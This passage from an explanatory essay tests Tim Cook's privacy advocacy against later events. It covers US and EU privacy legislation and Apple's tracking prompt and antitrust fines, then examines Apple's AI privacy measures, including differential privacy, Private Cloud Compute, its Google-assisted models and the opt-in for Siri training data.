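Before that, in January 2019, Cook wrote an article for Time magazine repeating his call for a federal law and the four rights from Brussels. He also proposed that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, set up a clearinghouse where all data brokers would have to register. People could then follow the sale of their data from one company to another and have it deleted. In Brussels he had described this trade in detail but offered no remedy aimed at brokers. In the same week as the article, Senator Marco Rubio introduced a bill under which the Commission would only recommend privacy rules to Congress, as MacRumors' *Tim Cook Urges U.S. Congress to Pass Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2019) reported. California later adopted something close to Cook's idea in its Delete Act of 2023, which created a system through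 which residents can ask every registered broker to delete their data with a single request.

On 28 January 2021 Cook spoke at another privacy conference, Computers, Privacy and Data Protection. He repeated the question he had asked in Brussels, "what kind of world do we want to live in?", and said the network of data brokers and trackers was now "more present in our lives than it has ever been". The transcript in *Cook* (Snell, 2021) shows two changes since 2018. First, Cook attacked the theory that "all engagement is good engagement", and blamed algorithms for recommending extremist groups because such content keeps people online. This put more blame on how platforms rank posts, though he still tied it to the goal of collecting data. Second, he spent much of the speech on what Apple was about to do.

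The main measure was App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced that spring. An app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites must first ask them. If they refuse, Apple withholds the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Before the change, companies could use the identifier unless the owner found the setting to turn it off. Wired's *Apple's Privacy Mythology Doesn't Match Reality* (2021) reported that only 25% of users agreed to tracking once apps had to ask, whereas nearly 75% had previously allowed it by not opting out.

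These figures weaken Zuckerberg's claim that people want relevant advertisements, but they don't refute it, because the prompt asks about tracking and doesn't tell people that refusing will make their advertisements less relevant. The figures do show that many people had never really made the choice that companies attributed to them. *Apple's privacy bet — grandstanding or not — is good for consumers* (sauvik.me) argued that such features help people whatever Apple's reasons for building them, which is the best reply to the charge of self-interest.

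Competition regulators objected to how Apple made apps ask users for permission to track them. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not meet the legal requirements for consent, so other companies had to show a second prompt. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice, while Apple's own apps did not face the same burden. Italy's authority fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025 on similar grounds.

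Apple responds that its own apps do not track people across other companies' products. But Apple also sells advertising, so it was setting terms for its competitors. Bogost had suggested in 2019 that a real commitment to privacy might protect Apple from antitrust complaints. It did not do so in France or Italy, although neither country's antitrust authority told Apple to stop asking users for permission.

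### The missing federal law

Cook was still pressing Congress for a national privacy law in April 2022, when he spoke at a privacy conference in Washington. He also warned against the Open App Markets Act, a bill that would have loosened Apple's control over how people install apps. He argued that it would weaken privacy, according to AdExchanger's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Calls For A Federal Data Privacy Law*. Apple made a similar argument in Europe in September 2025, when it asked the European Commission to repeal the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Apple has thus supported privacy law while citing privacy to oppose laws that threaten its App Store revenue. The security concern has some basis, since Apple does not review apps from other stores as closely as its own, but Apple's financial interest means it is not a neutral judge of the risk.

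The best chance for a federal privacy law came in 2022. That June, Cook wrote to congressional leaders offering "strong support" for a draft of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, according to IAPP's *Apple on board with federal privacy discussion draft* (2022). A House committee approved the bill by a large majority in July, but the full House never voted on it. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024 when the committee cancelled its session to consider the bill.

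House Republicans tried again in 2026 with the SECURE Data Act. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported that supporters at a June hearing wanted one national standard because 22 states had passed their own privacy laws. Opponents called the bill a weak framework that favoured companies over consumers. Hawaii's consumer protection office objected that it would prevent states from passing stronger privacy laws as new risks appeared (Maui Now, *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act*, 2026).

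Cook had not said in Brussels whether a federal law should override state laws. A federal law that set only a minimum would leave companies with the patchwork of state laws they complain about, while one that set a maximum could mean that people in states with strong laws lose protection. A company could therefore support "a comprehensive federal privacy law", as nearly every large technology company did in 2018, while wanting less privacy protection than some Americans already have.

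Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) described the Republican bill as a proposed American alternative to Europe's regulations, whereas Cook had wanted the United States to follow Europe. Later in June, House negotiators agreed to add privacy and data broker provisions to a children's online safety bill, a narrower measure that both parties supported. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills by September, but the country still had no comprehensive privacy law.

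### Europe reconsiders its rules

In Brussels, Cook had told regulators that other countries, including his own, should now "follow your lead", according to the Los Angeles Times. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other EU digital laws. Rijo (2026) reported in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that its supporters expected it to save €5 billion by 2029.

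The member states' governments agreed on their version on 21 October 2026. It includes a new GDPR article that would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the ground of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Legitimate interest is already one of the GDPR's six legal grounds, and it requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. Many AI developers rely on it today, but lawyers dispute whether they may. The new article would largely settle that dispute in the developers' favour.

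Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner, warned in September that AI companies would be free to use "everything we have ever entered into digital systems" (quoted in The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). His organisation, noyb, called the governments' decision "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Business groups had the opposite complaint. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' organisation, accused the governments of retreating from simplification. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments had kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and so left the law's reach largely as it was.

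Schrems's warning overstates the change, which would partly confirm what developers already do. But explicit permission would make it harder for people to challenge AI training in court and encourage companies that have held back because of the legal risk. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the governments and the Commission.

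## Whether Apple built AI without giving up privacy

Cook said in Brussels that great AI and great privacy could go together, and Apple's own products are the best test of that claim. An AI system needs some personal data to answer a request, such as a person's calendar when they ask what they are doing tomorrow, and its developers may also have used many people's data to train it. Apple has taken unusual care to protect the data in requests. Its record on training is less clear, because its latest models rely on Google's technology and, since September 2026, it has asked users to let it train on their conversations with Siri.

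### Keeping data on the phone

On-device processing means running a model on the user's own phone or computer. Apple uses a model on the iPhone to identify urgent notifications, so the messages don't have to leave the phone. The Photos app recognises faces in the same way. This is the strongest form of data minimisation, because the company never receives the data and so cannot lose, sell or hand it over.

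But a phone has far less memory and computing power than a server, so it can only run fairly small models. The phone also still holds a great deal of information about its owner, and a more capable assistant needs to search more of that information. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes the new Siri as more useful for finding details on a phone but warns that this comes with "deeper access".

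### Learning from noisy answers

Apple also wants to know how people use its products, and since 2016 it has used differential privacy to find out. Suppose it wants to count the people who used a certain emoji this week. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. If the coin lands heads, the phone reports whether its owner used the emoji. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and lets the second toss decide whether it reports "yes" or "no".

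If 40% of the phones report "yes", Apple can work out the true rate. Half of the phones answered at random, and half of those reported "yes", which accounts for 25 percentage points. The other 15 points came from the half that gave the true answer, so the true rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. But Apple cannot be sure of any one person's true answer, because any "yes" may have come from the coin.

The strength of this protection is measured by its privacy loss, ε. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ε, so a lower ε means more privacy. Here, a phone reports "yes" with a probability of 75% if its owner used the emoji and 25% if not. The ratio is 3, so the privacy loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. Losses add up over repeated reports. If Apple asked the same phone the same question ten times, with fresh coin tosses each time, the ratio could reach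 3^10, or about 59,000, and the noise would hide very little.

*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), by Tang, Korolova and colleagues, found that each piece of data a Mac sent had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, but that Apple allowed a total loss of up to 16 each day. At a loss of 16, the data sent could be up to nearly nine million times as likely to come from one set of user data as from another. Most users probably lost much less than the limit.

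Apple told Wired that the researchers should not have added up the privacy losses for different kinds of data, because it did not link one kind to another and discarded identifying details such as IP addresses. That may well have been true, but users still had to trust Apple to handle the data properly once it arrived, and adding noise on the device is meant to make that trust unnecessary.

### The Siri recordings

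In July 2019, nine months after the Brussels speech, The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to Siri recordings to grade the assistant's responses. One contractor described hearing medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri had been activated by mistake. Apple said that it reviewed less than 1% of each day's Siri activations and did not link them to users' Apple IDs. But it had not clearly told users that people might listen, so it failed to respect the right to knowledge that Cook had demanded.

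Apple suspended the programme in August 2019 and apologised. It then stopped keeping audio unless users opted in, and allowed only its own employees to listen. Users also brought a class action, alleging that Siri had recorded them without being asked and that advertisers had benefited from their conversations. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement made public in January 2025. Afterwards Apple said it used opt-in recordings "solely" to improve Siri, and Heise's *Siri class action lawsuit* reported that Apple also said it did not sell Siri data or use it for advertising.

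Apple invaded people's privacy here because it wanted to improve Siri, and real speech was the easiest way to find Siri's mistakes. It didn't need a personal profile or an advertising business to do so.

### Private Cloud Compute

Some requests need a larger model than a phone can run. Encryption protects a request on its way to a server, but the server normally has to decrypt it before a model can use it, and the company that owns the server could then read it. In June 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which it designed to prevent this. A request goes through four steps:

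1. The phone works out whether its own model can handle the request. If not, it picks out the data that the task needs.
2. The phone checks cryptographic evidence of what software the available servers are running. It encrypts the request so that only servers with software listed in a public log can read it.
3. The request passes through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
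4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the data. Apple left out the tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running server.

Apple publishes the server software so that outsiders can check whether it stores or leaks data. According to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access, and it pays researchers who find serious flaws. The public log makes it difficult for Apple to swap in different software secretly, because phones would not send requests to software that isn't in the log. Researchers still cannot inspect every machine, so they have to trust the hardware that verifies the software, but users of most cloud services have little more than the company's word to rely on.

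The system protects only the data that passes through it. When someone uses Siri to search the web, Apple stores the search by default and uses it to improve its products, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Apple links the search to a random identifier rather than the user's account, and users can turn this storage off. Apple therefore does keep some data about what people search for, though little compared with a data broker's file.

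### Training on invented emails

Private Cloud Compute deletes the conversations that would show Apple where its models go wrong. In April 2025 Apple described a partial solution. It generates a large number of artificial emails, such as invitations to lunch, and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It sends the embeddings to phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone compares them with a few of its owner's real emails and reports which artificial email is closest. Differential privacy hides any one phone's choice. Apple then uses the artificial emails chosen most often to produce more realistic training data, as Heise's *Faulty Apple Intelligence* explained.

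In the privacy forum thread *Apple details on-device Apple Intelligence training system using user data*, one member summed this up as Apple starting to train AI on user data, and another replied that the emails themselves never left the phone. The second description is more accurate, though Apple does learn something from the emails. Apple can use the method to learn which of its own guesses look most like real emails, but not to discover a kind of message it never thought to generate or to find out why a conversation with Siri failed.

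Apple was less careful with bug reports. That month, AppleInsider reported that people who submitted bug reports for test versions of iOS apparently could not opt out of letting Apple use their uploaded files to train AI.

### The models Apple built with Google

In June 2026 Apple announced its third generation of foundation models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple gave the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) only for the two models that run on devices.

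| Model | Size | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion parameters | On the device | General tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | On Apple's most capable devices | More natural voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not given | Apple's own servers | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not given | Apple's own servers | Making and editing images |
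| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not given | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning, multi-step tasks |

AFM 3 Core Advanced would normally be too large for a phone's working memory. Apple keeps the whole model in the phone's storage and loads only the parts needed for each request. This eases the main limit on processing data on the device, which supports Cook's claim, at least for people who can afford the newest devices.

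Apple asked its own graders to compare the new models with those from 2025. They preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of text prompts and its predecessor on 23.3%, and had no preference on the rest. The server model improved more, with graders preferring AFM 3 Cloud 64.7% of the time and the old model 8.7%. AFM 3 Cloud Pro then raised graders' overall satisfaction by roughly another 10%. Apple published no comparison with other companies' models, so these large gains don't establish that its AI was "great".

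The largest model brought a new privacy problem because it runs on Google's computers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps full control of the software and that phones will trust only software Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses. For the most sensitive components, it requires evidence from at least two independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't vouch for a tampered machine.

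Apple said the move kept the same privacy guarantees, but the engineers also wrote that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping" towards the full set of protections over the summer. According to InfoQ (2026), the rollout was a preview, and Apple's own servers continued to run alongside it. In July Apple added a notice to features that send data to Google's servers (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features*). If the protections work as described, Google cannot read the requests and so does not gain a new source of personal data.

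Google's part in building the models is a bigger problem for Cook's claim. Apple used the technologies behind Gemini, Google's family of AI models, but has not explained in detail what it took from them. Google uses people's conversations with its Gemini app to improve its AI unless they change their settings. Apple's models may therefore be better partly because of data that Apple would not have collected itself. Apple has good evidence that a company can run capable AI privately, but much weaker evidence that a company can develop it from scratch under the same rules.

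### Asking users for their conversations

Before September 2026, Apple promised not to train its AI on users' private data or interactions. The promise appeared in its disclosure of 1 January, which listed its training sources as public web pages, licensed and purchased data, open-source data, user studies and synthetic data (Apple, 2026). In May, Heise's *New chatbot Siri* cited a Bloomberg report that Apple would probably contrast itself with competitors that train on what their users type.

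Apple then added an exception to the promise. In August its privacy page for the United Arab Emirates still had the old wording, "We do not use our users' private personal data or their interactions" to train foundation models. On its current American page, Apple adds "unless you explicitly choose to help improve them". MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training* dated the same change on Apple's research site to the end of August. Furno (2026) noticed in *Apple ouvre discrètement la porte à l’entraînement de ses IA* that the American privacy page had changed by 14 September but the French one had not.

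Apple released iOS 27 that day, with a new version of Siri called Siri AI. When people turn it on, Apple asks them to help "improve foundation models and Siri" by sharing what they say and type to Siri, Dictation and Translate (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). They can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". Apple had long asked for similar data, but its *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off* had described the purpose as improving those products and related language features. Apple now asks again even if people had agreed to the old setting (iMagazine, 2026, *iOS 27 pyta ponownie o zgodę na udostępnianie danych*). That was the right decision, since agreeing to help correct a voice assistant doesn't imply agreeing to train a general AI model.

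Miller wrote that Apple was not changing the type of data it collected, only how it used that data. That is true of the broad categories, but the data may now reveal more because Siri AI comes with an app for longer conversations. Someone who used to ask Siri to set a timer might now discuss a divorce with it, and people who opt in also share their history from the app.

Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quoted AppleInsider's criticism that Apple had reversed its position and it was unclear whether the "review personnel" who might read the data worked for Apple or a contractor. For the older setting, Apple promises in *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* that only its employees can hear the audio, but says merely that "graders" may review other data. A reviewer may also see related details, such as the names of a user's contacts. Apple keeps the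 data for up to two years, or longer for the small part that people have reviewed.

MacTechNews criticised the prompt's design. The button for agreeing is blue and prominent, while the one for refusing is grey, and "Not Now" suggests that Apple will ask again. Apple holds other companies to a stricter standard when they ask to track people. Apple's tracking prompt gives both answers equal prominence, and an app cannot keep showing it to someone who has refused.

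The defence is that Apple asks first and shares nothing if the user refuses. MacTechNews contrasted this with AI companies that store whole conversations and mention it in the small print. Apple also says it tries to remove personal details, doesn't use the data for marketing profiles and never sells it. It labels the data with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's account, which makes it hard to connect what someone says on different days. But a conversation can still identify people if they mention their own name or address.

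The opt-in therefore does not contradict what Cook said about "huge personal profiles", because Apple has designed the system so that it should not end up with a profile of anyone. But the opt-in conflicts with Apple's earlier promise, which had no exceptions. It also weakens the broader impression Cook gave that companies that want more data are being lazy, because Apple evidently thinks real conversations would improve its models.

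People whose personal details appear on public web pages get less choice than Apple's customers. Apple filters out data such as credit card numbers and says it does not build profiles from web data. Website owners can opt out of its crawling, and individuals can object to the use of particular pages. But Apple does not ask these individuals first, and most probably do not know they can object.

### Why Siri was late

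Apple announced a more personal Siri in June 2024, postponed it in March 2025 and released Siri AI in September 2026. The delay seemed to confirm the old warning that a company collecting little data would fall behind in AI. EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* argued that Apple's restraint had contributed to its weaker AI, but forecast that Siri would overtake Gemini in voice assistant users in 2027.

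Protecting privacy probably made it harder for Apple to build AI. Apple had less feedback from real conversations than its rivals, had to fit useful models onto phones, and had to build a new kind of server before it could offer larger ones. But privacy is unlikely to be the main reason Apple fell behind. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, mostly on web pages and books, long before it had millions of people's chats to learn from. Apple could have used similar sources without collecting more data from its customers.

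Apple's own decisions explain more. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi beantwortet, warum man Chatbots ablehnte*, Apple's AI chief, John Giannandrea, and its software chief, Craig Federighi, had rejected generative AI until ChatGPT's success forced them to reconsider. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Apple's finance chief had more than halved a planned increase in the AI team's chip budget. In June 2025, Federighi said that Apple had to replace its first design for the new Siri because it was not reliable enough. Apple announced in December 2025 that Giannandrea would step down, according to MacRumors.

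The 2026 models are also evidence that privacy was not the main cause. Apple said it had trained them without its users' private data or interactions, and its graders still found them much better than the previous year's models. Google's help weakens this evidence, for the reason already given, but Apple did not have to start collecting its customers' conversations to improve the models.

iPhone and iPad users in the European Union were still waiting when iOS 27 came out. Apple said it could not meet the European Commission's requirements without weakening the protection of users' data, according to MacTechNews' *Sprachmodelle in Siri AI bald austauschbar?*. The dispute is partly about whether rival AI systems should get access to the same data as Siri, so Apple's privacy argument again aligns with its commercial interests.
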